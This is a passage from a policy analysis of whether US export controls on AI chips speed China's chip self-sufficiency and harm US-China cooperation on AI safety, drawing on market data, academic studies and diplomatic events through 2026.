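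Critics therefore have to show that China is replacing foreign chips faster than it would have if there were no controls and Nvidia could sell there freely. Fast growth at Chinese chipmakers doesn't show this, because the state would have supported them and the worldwide AI boom would have brought them orders anyway.

### How many AI chips Chinese companies sell

Chinese companies sold about 1.65 million AI chips at home in 2025, or 41% of the market, according to IDC figures in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. In the first half of 2026, they sold about 64% of 2 million chips. Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s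 AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026), although Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia's share in China was zero.

The rise in the Chinese share from 41% to 64% overstates the pace of indigenization, because about half of it came from lower foreign sales. Compared with the average pace of 2025, Chinese sales rose by about 55% and foreign sales fell by nearly 40%. If foreign sales had held steady, the Chinese share would have been about 52%.

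The share also counts a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company sells it, wherever the parts come from. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into Huawei's Ascend processors. Some of the chips counted as Chinese therefore probably contain silicon made in Taiwan.

Chinese companies seem to be replacing Nvidia first in running finished models. According to IDC figures in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026), shipments of graphics processors, which developers mostly use for training, fell by 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026. Shipments of other AI chips, including those designed for running models, rose by almost 80% to more than a million, and four Chinese companies sold 95% of them.

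### How good the chips are

Unit counts are a poor measure of performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at perhaps 60% to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and has about a seventh of the 4-bit throughput of Nvidia's newer B300. These estimates come from *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart 2026), published on a small trade site, and deserve some caution. In 2025, ITIF reported that analysts expected the 910C to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of its cost. The two claims may come from one estimate that someone misreported.

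Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring many of them together into what it calls super-nodes. It has deployed more than 1,000 of these with its 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will have twice the performance and will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with further models in 2028 and 2029.

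SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the current Ascend 950PR. It has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each pass can place a pattern slightly out of position, which lowers the yield, or share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. Critics who stress learning have a good case here, because engineers can raise output by improving yield. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips and 20 of them work, learning to make 40 work doubles the factory's output without new machines.

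SMIC is also expanding. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of raising output in its most advanced processes fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month over two years, and to half a million by 2030. China's own lithography machines can help only with the easier part of this work. According to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026), the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE says its dry machines, which have air between the lens and the wafer, have helped make more than 10 million wafers. The finest layers need machines that have water in that gap or use extreme ultraviolet light.

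Huawei is trying to make denser chips without better lithography by stacking circuits in layers. It claims 53.5% more transistors per unit of area for its first such phone chip, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the approach could give Huawei chips by 2031 that are as dense as those TSMC plans for 2028 (quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, 2026). Even if everything works, Huawei would be about three years behind TSMC in density.

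High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may hold back Chinese output more than processors do, since Nvidia has many times more of it than Huawei. The layers of an HBM stack are ordinary memory, or DRAM, which the Chinese company CXMT makes in large volumes. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Global Times, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, seven times that of a year earlier. Its chief executive credited new capacity and high prices caused by a worldwide shortage, so the growth is weak evidence of progress in HBM. High prices for ordinary memory may even give CXMT less commercial reason to switch to HBM, which is harder to make, although Beijing could press it to. Huawei has announced its own HBM for the Ascend 950 series, but public figures on Chinese HBM output are scarce.

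### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source of the forecast | What it measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, in World Journal | Chinese sellers' share of China's AI chip market | 83% in 2027, 88% in 2028 |
| Ren Zhengfei, founder of Huawei, in The Cipher Brief | Self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain | More than 70% by 2028 |
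| Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade publication | Self-sufficiency in advanced chips | 66% by 2035 |

The Digitimes figure comes from *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026). Ren told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies toward his target. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the date was not credible for leading-edge chips, though it might be achievable for older chips and packaging. Ren also had reason to sound confident in front of Xi.

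UBS's 88% forecast could come true even if China doesn't close the gap in compute, because the share would also rise if Washington or Beijing kept more Nvidia chips out. UBS also expects sales of Chinese AI chips to grow about sixfold between 2025 and 2030, to more than 10 million, or a little over 40% a year. World sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep pace, the average Chinese chip would have to become about 1.7 times as powerful every year. Huawei plans improvements in that range, but they depend on factories and memory it does not yet have.

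Chinese chipmakers cannot currently meet existing demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that supply cannot keep up. The price of its 950PR chip had already risen by about 20%. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028.

If Huawei already sells every chip that SMIC can make, blocking an Nvidia sale does not give Huawei another sale, which weakens the critics' case in the short run. Blocking the sale does let Huawei charge more and invest the extra money, and it makes investors more confident that customers will still be there when a new factory opens. Both effects take several years to raise output, because a chip factory takes that long to build and tune.

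### Studies of Chinese companies under American sanctions

The best causal evidence that export controls spur Chinese innovation comes from an older rule. In 2007, BIS began to require licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they might go to China's armed forces. It had dropped 18 of the 77 products on its draft list after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the difference in how they changed is the effect of the controls.

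Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell about 90% below their earlier average, and imports from the whole world fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Domestic suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies, but from a low base, since they became only 4.4 percentage points more likely to file any such patent.

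Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that companies respond to a cutoff by doing more research, but weaker evidence about AI chips. BIS dropped products partly because other countries sold them, so firms that imported those products may have differed in other ways, although other comparison methods gave similar results. Patents also do not measure output. In 2007, a Chinese engineer who wanted to copy an American component could usually still buy the foreign machines for making it, but today the controls cover many of those machines too.

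Studies of the Entity List, on which BIS has placed well over a thousand Chinese organisations, give mixed results. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms on the list with similar firms that were not. Being listed cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but did not significantly change the measures that predict bankruptcy. The data cannot show whether listed firms moved their business to new companies under other names. If some did, the true losses are smaller.

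Albertson and colleagues also review four papers that found that listed firms did more research or filed more patents. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed firms with comparable ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending, either in total or relative to firm size. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that sanctions reduced the patent output of Chinese firms that had worked with American inventors. Losing research partners may reduce a company's innovation even if the company is trying to increase it.

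These results are easier to reconcile if the controls mostly spur growth at companies other than the ones Washington lists. The New York Fed's Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024) that listed Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. A listed company could therefore shrink while its new suppliers grow, and the suppliers' growth produces indigenization.

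All these studies are limited because they compare some Chinese firms with others. If the October 2022 rule led Beijing to support the whole industry, sanctioned and unsanctioned firms would both benefit, and the comparison would cancel out that shared benefit. The studies could therefore miss the largest part of the controls' boost to the industry.

China's response has also gone beyond chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied open AI projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. Chinese researchers also turned toward methods that need less compute. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and DeepSeek's success could explain some of it. But software that needs fewer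 chips reduces China's dependence on foreign chips, much as new factories do.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Critics add that lost sales harm American research. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that selling chips to China pays for the next generation of American chips and denies Chinese companies the scale they need to compete.

Crosignani and colleagues measured part of the cost. They matched the BIS lists with supply-chain data and compared American companies that had sold to a listed Chinese firm with similar companies that had not. When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home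 or in friendly countries within three years. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no drop in research spending at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Companies affected by the October 2022 rule raised their research spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with 27% at the others. CSIS does not conclude that the controls helped. The rule affected companies that make products for AI data centres, which were booming, and without the controls they might have spent even more.

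The two studies can both be right, because Crosignani and colleagues cover many industries and a period mostly before the AI boom. Nvidia can probably do without China while American customers buy everything it makes, but the loss could matter more if that demand weakens. ITIF (2025) modeled a complete break with China, which has not happened, and estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Chip equipment makers are more exposed. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls will cripple American toolmakers, and that Chinese ones have improved enough to compete with them outside China.

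### When Beijing turns down chips on offer

If a shortage of foreign chips pushes China to make its own, selling it chips should slow that effort. The Trump administration tried this in 2025 and 2026, and the results have disappointed people on both sides of the argument.

After Washington approved sales of the H20 in August 2025, Chinese officials and state media warned companies against relying on American chips, according to FDD. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing also discouraged state-linked companies from buying the more powerful H200. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even the chips that Washington allows. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China in bulk, according to a Reuters report cited by Exame. That number seems inconsistent with Nvidia's statement the same month that it had made only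 limited shipments.

Chinese companies still want the chips. They helped generate licence applications for millions of H200s, and Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese data-centre projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit*. So the Chinese government is holding back imports that its companies would buy, presumably to protect the market for domestic chips and make developers write software for them.

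If Beijing decides how many Nvidia chips come in, an American offer to sell more does little to slow China's shift to domestic chips. Beijing can import enough to cover the shortfall in domestic supply and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Huawei would then lose few orders, while China would get more compute and the American lead would shrink. This weakens ITIF's case for selling. It also weakens the critics' case against the controls, because a government that limits imports anyway would have created much of the domestic demand even without the controls.

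Critics can answer that Washington taught Beijing to behave this way. More than ten years into its drive for self-reliance, China still bought about 1.5 million H20s when it could. Washington then blocked sales of the H20 and of chip-design software, and allowed both again within a few months. After that, a Chinese official could reasonably decide never to depend on an American licence again. On this view, the controls did spur China's chip industry, but most of that effect has already happened and selling chips now would not undo it.

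Beijing may also have allowed the earlier imports only because Huawei had too little to sell. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The H200 offer was a poor test because Washington attached so many conditions to it. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes the delays to customs disputes and Washington's conditions, as well as to Chinese advice to buy domestic chips. Beijing might have accepted a reliable offer without conditions, but it knows that American politics makes such an offer unlikely.

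### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on Nvidia chips help Huawei because Chinese customers have to look for another supplier, while controls on etching and lithography machines reduce SMIC's capacity to make Huawei's chips. The two kinds of control therefore have opposite effects on China's effort to build its own chip industry, at least for several years, and debates that lump them together tend to make little progress.

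This explains why groups that disagree about the chip controls both want to keep the equipment controls. ITIF calls the chip controls a failure but supports the equipment controls because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." FDD supports both and lists lithography tools among the inputs that China cannot reliably make itself. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that enforcing the equipment controls was the most important step in preventing a Chinese AI chip industry that could outcompete America's.

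The equipment controls, however, also encourage China to develop its own chipmaking tools. A Chinese factory that cannot buy from Applied Materials or Lam Research gives its first order to a Chinese toolmaker, which can then learn from working on a real production line. Chinese spending on chip equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025 even as total investment in chips dipped, according to The Cipher Brief. Triolo adds that American rules forced companies to withdraw their staff from Chinese factories, so the companies now know much less about what those factories can do.

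Toolmaking is probably the slowest part of the industry to replace, because a chip factory needs hundreds of different machines and one weak machine can ruin the yield. The delay is longer if allies also impose controls. Crosignani and colleagues note that Chinese companies under American sanctions bought more lithography machines from ASML for several years, until the Dutch government restricted sales. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) proposed suspending key allies' exemptions from American rules until those allies adopt matching rules.

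Together, the chip and equipment controls probably reduce the number of AI chips that China makes now and increase the number it will make some years later. Nobody knows when the increase will begin, though SMIC's expectation of a shortage into 2028 suggests that it is not imminent. The increase matters little if AI becomes dangerous or decisive by 2028, but it matters more if that happens in 2040, when China may have its own complete supply chain.

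### Why dependence does not come back

If Beijing is racing to build frontier AI, it would develop its own chip industry as fast as it could whatever Washington did, so the controls can add only a little. They could change much more if Beijing is sincere about being cautious. It would still need chips for hospitals, banks, phone networks and AI systems it considers safe, but it might be content to buy many of them abroad if they were cheap and reliable. Once the United States cuts it off, it has to make its own, because even a government that is cautious about frontier AI has no reason to let a rival decide how much computing power its country may have.

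The controls may therefore increase indigenization most when Beijing is least dangerous. A Chinese catch-up does less harm if Beijing is careful, and the extra indigenization only partly offsets that. A conditional Beijing falls somewhere in between, and its decision on indigenization probably depends on whether it thinks the controls are permanent. The stated aim of the December 2024 rules was to hold back China's own chip industry, which gave Beijing little reason to think the controls were temporary.

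Lifting the controls would not restore the old dependence. By then China would have paid for its factories and trained its engineers, and an existing factory can keep selling at any price above its running costs. Developers would have rewritten their software for Ascend chips and would have to spend money to switch back. Companies that grew because Nvidia was absent would lobby to keep it out. Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in persuading Americans that the controls are futile, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Its argument on this point is sound. The United States would also lose some of the bargaining power it gets from China's dependence, which a later president might want to use for a safety agreement.

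The worked example subtracted two points for the spur to China's chip industry, whichever type of Beijing the controls faced. The evidence is consistent with a smaller penalty, since the equipment controls hold back Chinese chipmakers for now and the drive for self-reliance was under way before 2022. But the controls would fail the no-regret test even if the spur were zero. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the results would be +6 against a racing Beijing, 0 against a conditional one and −4 against a sincere one, and the remaining loss would come entirely from missed cooperation on AI safety.

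## Whether the controls damage cooperation on AI safety

The worked example's figures for lost cooperation had the least evidence behind them, because nobody can observe an agreement that two governments might have signed but didn't. Estimates have to rely on theories about when a hostile act ruins an agreement, and on how Beijing and Washington have dealt with each other on AI since the controls began.

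The controls could damage cooperation on AI safety in two ways. Chinese leaders may take them as proof that Washington wants to hold China down, and then see an American proposal to limit dangerous AI as another attempt to do so. The controls may also weaken the people in Beijing who argue for restraint, because their opponents can say that restraint is too risky for a country short of chips.

### When a hostile act ruins an agreement

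The political scientist Robert Jervis described the first route in general terms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Those states respond, and both sides can end up worse off even though neither wanted a conflict. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI chips fit the second condition well, because a model trained on them can find flaws in a power grid's software for either the grid's owner or an attacker. The controls are just as ambiguous. An American official can sincerely see them as protection against a stronger Chinese army, while a Chinese official sees a rival deciding how much computing power China may have.

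Jervis thought that whether firmness works depends on the rival's intentions. His earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasts two models. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness, so firmness works. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, and firmness confirms its fears. Following either model does harm if the other is true. The deterrence model fits a Beijing that is racing for an advantage in AI, and the spiral model fits one that sincerely wants to cooperate on safety.

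In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains when fear ruins cooperation. He defines trust as one state's estimate of the chance that the other would rather cooperate than take advantage of it. A state that wants to cooperate will risk doing so only if that estimate is above some minimum.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a conditional Beijing puts a value of 10 on both countries restraining frontier AI, 6 on racing while the United States restrains itself, 4 on both racing, and 0 on restraining itself while the United States races. If p is the chance that Washington would keep its side of an agreement, Beijing does better by restraint when

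10p + 0 × (1 − p) ≥ 6p + 4(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 0.5.

If Beijing were intent on racing, it would value racing against a restrained United States at more than the 10 it would assign to mutual restraint, so it would never restrain itself, however much it trusted Washington.

When Washington imposes chip controls, Beijing revises its estimate of how likely Washington is to be trustworthy. A Washington that wanted to hold China down would impose them, say, 90% of the time. A trustworthy Washington might also impose them because it would still worry about the Chinese army. The table shows Beijing's trust afterwards under two assumptions about how often a trustworthy Washington would impose controls.

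| Trust before the controls | Trust after, if a trustworthy Washington would impose them 60% of the time | Trust after, if it would impose them 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 73% | 57% |

If an agreement requires at least 50% trust, the controls ruin one only in the middle row, where Beijing's trust starts at 60% and falls to 33% in one case and to the minimum itself in the other. When trust starts at 40%, there is no agreement to lose, and when it starts at 80%, it stays above the minimum. So the critics need to show that Beijing's trust was above the minimum before the controls, but not far above it, and that the controls looked like something a trustworthy government would rarely do.

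American officials can influence the second point by how they write and explain a rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only to large amounts of compute and exempts commercial recommender systems, which is roughly what a government worried about frontier models would do. WilmerHale's complaint that the threshold is notably low is some evidence against that motive. Beijing probably also learns less from a new rule than it did from the first one in 2022, since Chinese officials now expect further rules.

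Trust also matters less if inspectors can catch cheating early. If early detection raises Beijing's payoff from 0 to 3 when it restrains itself and Washington cheats, the minimum trust needed falls from 50% to 20%, and an agreement could survive in five of the six cases in the table. The controls can raise that minimum. A country with fewer chips would fall further behind if its rival broke an agreement, so the compute gap that makes Washington less afraid to sign may make Beijing more afraid. The strength of this effect is hard to gauge because having fewer chips also makes racing less attractive to Beijing.

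Kydd's remedy for distrust is a costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would not, because it would have to give up too much. His main example is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1987 accepted a treaty that removed more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones, and a year later announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 men. An expansionist Soviet Union would hardly have done either, and Western governments gradually changed their minds about Soviet intentions. By this standard, a statement that people should control AI is very weak evidence of trustworthiness, since either type of government can make it without giving anything up, while a binding limit on a country's own AI companies would be much stronger evidence.

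### What Chinese officials think the controls are for

Chinese leaders interpreted the controls as containment early on. In March 2023, five months after the first rule, Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. When he met President Biden at Woodside, California, that November, he said that holding back Chinese technology amounted to containing China's development and depriving its people of their right to it. A year later he listed that right, along with Taiwan, among four red lines that Washington must not cross.

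American officials made this interpretation easy to hold. They had said they wanted as large a lead as possible, and in December 2024 they said they wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced technologies itself. A government that cared only about runaway AI would have had less reason to announce either goal. Chinese leaders also had a political interest in the interpretation, because a foreign enemy helps to justify spending on the domestic chip industry, but they could have drawn most of it from what American officials had said.

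### From Bletchley to Lima

BIS tightened the controls on 17 October 2023, and 15 days later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the declaration acknowledged potentially catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Two weeks after China signed, Xi agreed with Biden at Woodside to hold government talks on AI. If the October rule hurt cooperation, the harm was too slow or too small to show in these events.

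The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the controls, in the American delegation. According to the Chinese account, translated by the Chinese technology policy blog Geopolitechs (2024), China sent its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his main job was overall relations with the United States.

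Both delegations used the first AI dialogue partly to complain. Keaten and Chan (2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*) reported that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure". In the English account published by China's State Council, the Chinese side "made clear its solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". The translations differ because the Chinese officials' word, *daya*, roughly means pressing something down. In the same account, the Chinese side supported a global framework for governing AI, with the United Nations as the main channel. Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no concrete result.

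China attended the talks but objected to the controls there. A week later, analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted the objection and thought it "impossible to fully compartmentalise" a dialogue on AI from the general state of US-China relations (RSIS, 2024).

When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments discussed a second round of talks, but they did not hold it before Biden left office in January 2025. The American election and the change of government could explain this even if the controls had no effect.

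A stronger example for the critics came in between, although it had nothing to do with chips. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held their first such talks in years the previous November. Beijing was willing to suspend talks meant to prevent a catastrophe in order to protest over a separate dispute.

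China had by then lived with the controls for 21 months without suspending any talks over them, as their supporters can point out. But Taiwan is the issue on which Beijing is least willing to compromise, and that November Xi put the right to development on the same list of red lines. Beijing has at least given itself grounds for suspending talks over chips, as it did over Taiwan.

At their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms-control talks between the two countries were still suspended. China could agree to this statement while refusing meetings in which its officials would have had to explain its nuclear forces, which suggests that the statement required little of China.

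Sixteen days after Lima, BIS issued the December 2024 rules on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. China retaliated within a day by banning exports of certain minerals to the United States, but it did not renounce the Lima statement. Officials must have been drafting the American rules when the presidents met, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that agreeing on nuclear weapons had brought China no concessions on chips. The two governments did not hold official AI talks again for 21 months.

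### How the talks resumed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, four months after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. On the way home, he said that AI guardrails and the H200 had both been on the agenda, according to The Next Web (2026). The following week, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it.

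The timing fits the critics' argument, because the official talks lapsed while the controls were tightening and resumed once they had loosened. But by then the two countries also had a trade truce, Trump liked summits with Xi, and AI systems had become more capable and more worrying to both governments. With only one lapse and one resumption, it is impossible to tell how much the controls mattered compared with these other factors.

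The centre for AI governance at Shanghai's Fudan University thought the May summit had made the handling of AI more pragmatic (*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* stressed instead that the new US-Chinese Board of Trade, a body for bargaining over "non-sensitive goods", seemed to exclude chips, AI and export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, the controls gave Beijing a reason to keep talking, but one unrelated to AI safety.

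When news of the planned AI talks came out in July, some Chinese commentators also questioned Washington's motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, shortly after China had announced AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected more American restrictions and thought these would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. Such distrust could undermine an agreement even if the controls were lifted, because a rival that seeks restraint out of fear has a reason to abandon it once it feels safe.

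American and Chinese officials held the first AI talks of Trump's second term on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American effort. The AI dialogue has therefore been connected to the dispute over chips from the start.

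On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue that would next meet by November. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails that week.

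### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The sequence in November 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test, because Washington tightened the controls three days before the presidents met.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times. He did not say a new rule was coming.

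BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington had abused export controls and that the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, and asked Washington to return to settling differences by consultation. It did not mention the AI dialogue or threaten to leave it, whereas the Foreign Ministry had suspended talks in July 2024.

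Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to People's Daily Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. This account, written by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the chip rule, and Xi's only pointed remarks in it concern Taiwan. In Xi's sentence on AI, People's Daily Online has "security risks" and Global Times has "safety risks", because *anquan* means both.

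The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called a new position for him. Xinhua reported neither a military agreement nor joint guardrails. Either the Americans were describing something looser than an agreement, or Beijing did not want to publish it so soon after the rule. But an agreement that only one side has described is a weak basis for trust.

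The two governments have added little since. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how the understanding would work.

The rule did not stop the presidents from meeting or from speaking warmly about AI. But Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the meeting as a chance for him to show that Beijing could sustain engagement with Washington. This gave him an unusually strong reason to avoid a quarrel, and a better test will come when that reason is gone. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and many data centres abroad will have to stop serving large Chinese customers in mid-February unless BIS gives them licences.

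Chinese experts connected the rule to the wider relationship. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, was more relaxed and thought working teams should now carry out what the presidents had agreed. Both spoke to the state newspaper Global Times for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen's demand concerned economic and trade ties, and neither man said China would cooperate less on AI safety because of the rule.

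### The people in Beijing who argue for restraint

The second way the controls can damage cooperation is by weakening the case for restraint inside the Chinese government, whose internal debates outsiders can barely see. A Chinese official or scientist who wants limits on frontier AI has to persuade the leadership that the danger is real and that restraint would not leave China permanently behind. The controls don't affect the first claim, but they make the second harder to defend, because Washington has said that it wants China behind. They also strengthen opponents of limits, since the ministries and companies that build domestic chips get more money and attention with each new rule.

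A dispute among researchers suggests that the controls may also harm cooperation in a subtler way. Zilan Qian, an AI policy researcher from China, argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label harms the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She described American researchers who told Chinese colleagues about their work on the controls and assumed they would approve. This account of her argument comes from a reply to it, siliconranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*. If "AI safety" comes to mean denying chips to China, a Chinese scientist who works on it has to explain to her superiors why she is helping a rival. That could make people less willing to speak, and official statements would not show it.

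The visible evidence suggests that the controls have not damaged cooperation. In December 2024, the same month BIS issued new rules, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary safety pledge. Two months later, the government-backed China AI Safety and Development Association began work. While the controls have been in force, Chinese and Western scientists have also kept meeting in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Siddiqui and colleagues describe two early statements from the series, issued in Ditchley, England, and in Beijing, which set red lines such as AI systems copying themselves without permission or deceiving regulators. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, signed both.

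Advocates of restraint seem to have gained influence since 2022, at least in that they have more institutions and more official attention. Perhaps they would have gained more without the controls. They may also have won only concessions that required little sacrifice, since none of these gains obliges a Chinese company to slow down. Any harm from the controls would show in a decision that required China to give something up, and Beijing has not publicly faced one.

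### Whether talks and controls can be kept apart

In the reply to Qian, the pseudonymous author siliconranch concedes that the controls hamper engagement somewhat and that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to welcome them. But siliconranch argues that controls and engagement can coexist, partly because "the two faces are usually different". The US government and RAND work on controls, while organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing group, handle engagement. Siliconranch also stresses that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and don't need Western instruction.

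This is convincing for scientists but much less so for governments. The Commerce Department attended the Geneva meeting. In November 2026, Bessent, who speaks for the American side of the AI dialogue, told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the same interview he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that "the remote access has been curtailed". A Chinese negotiator who hears both messages from the same man would find it hard to treat them as separate policies. Verified limits on AI would need governments, because private groups can't inspect another country's data centres.

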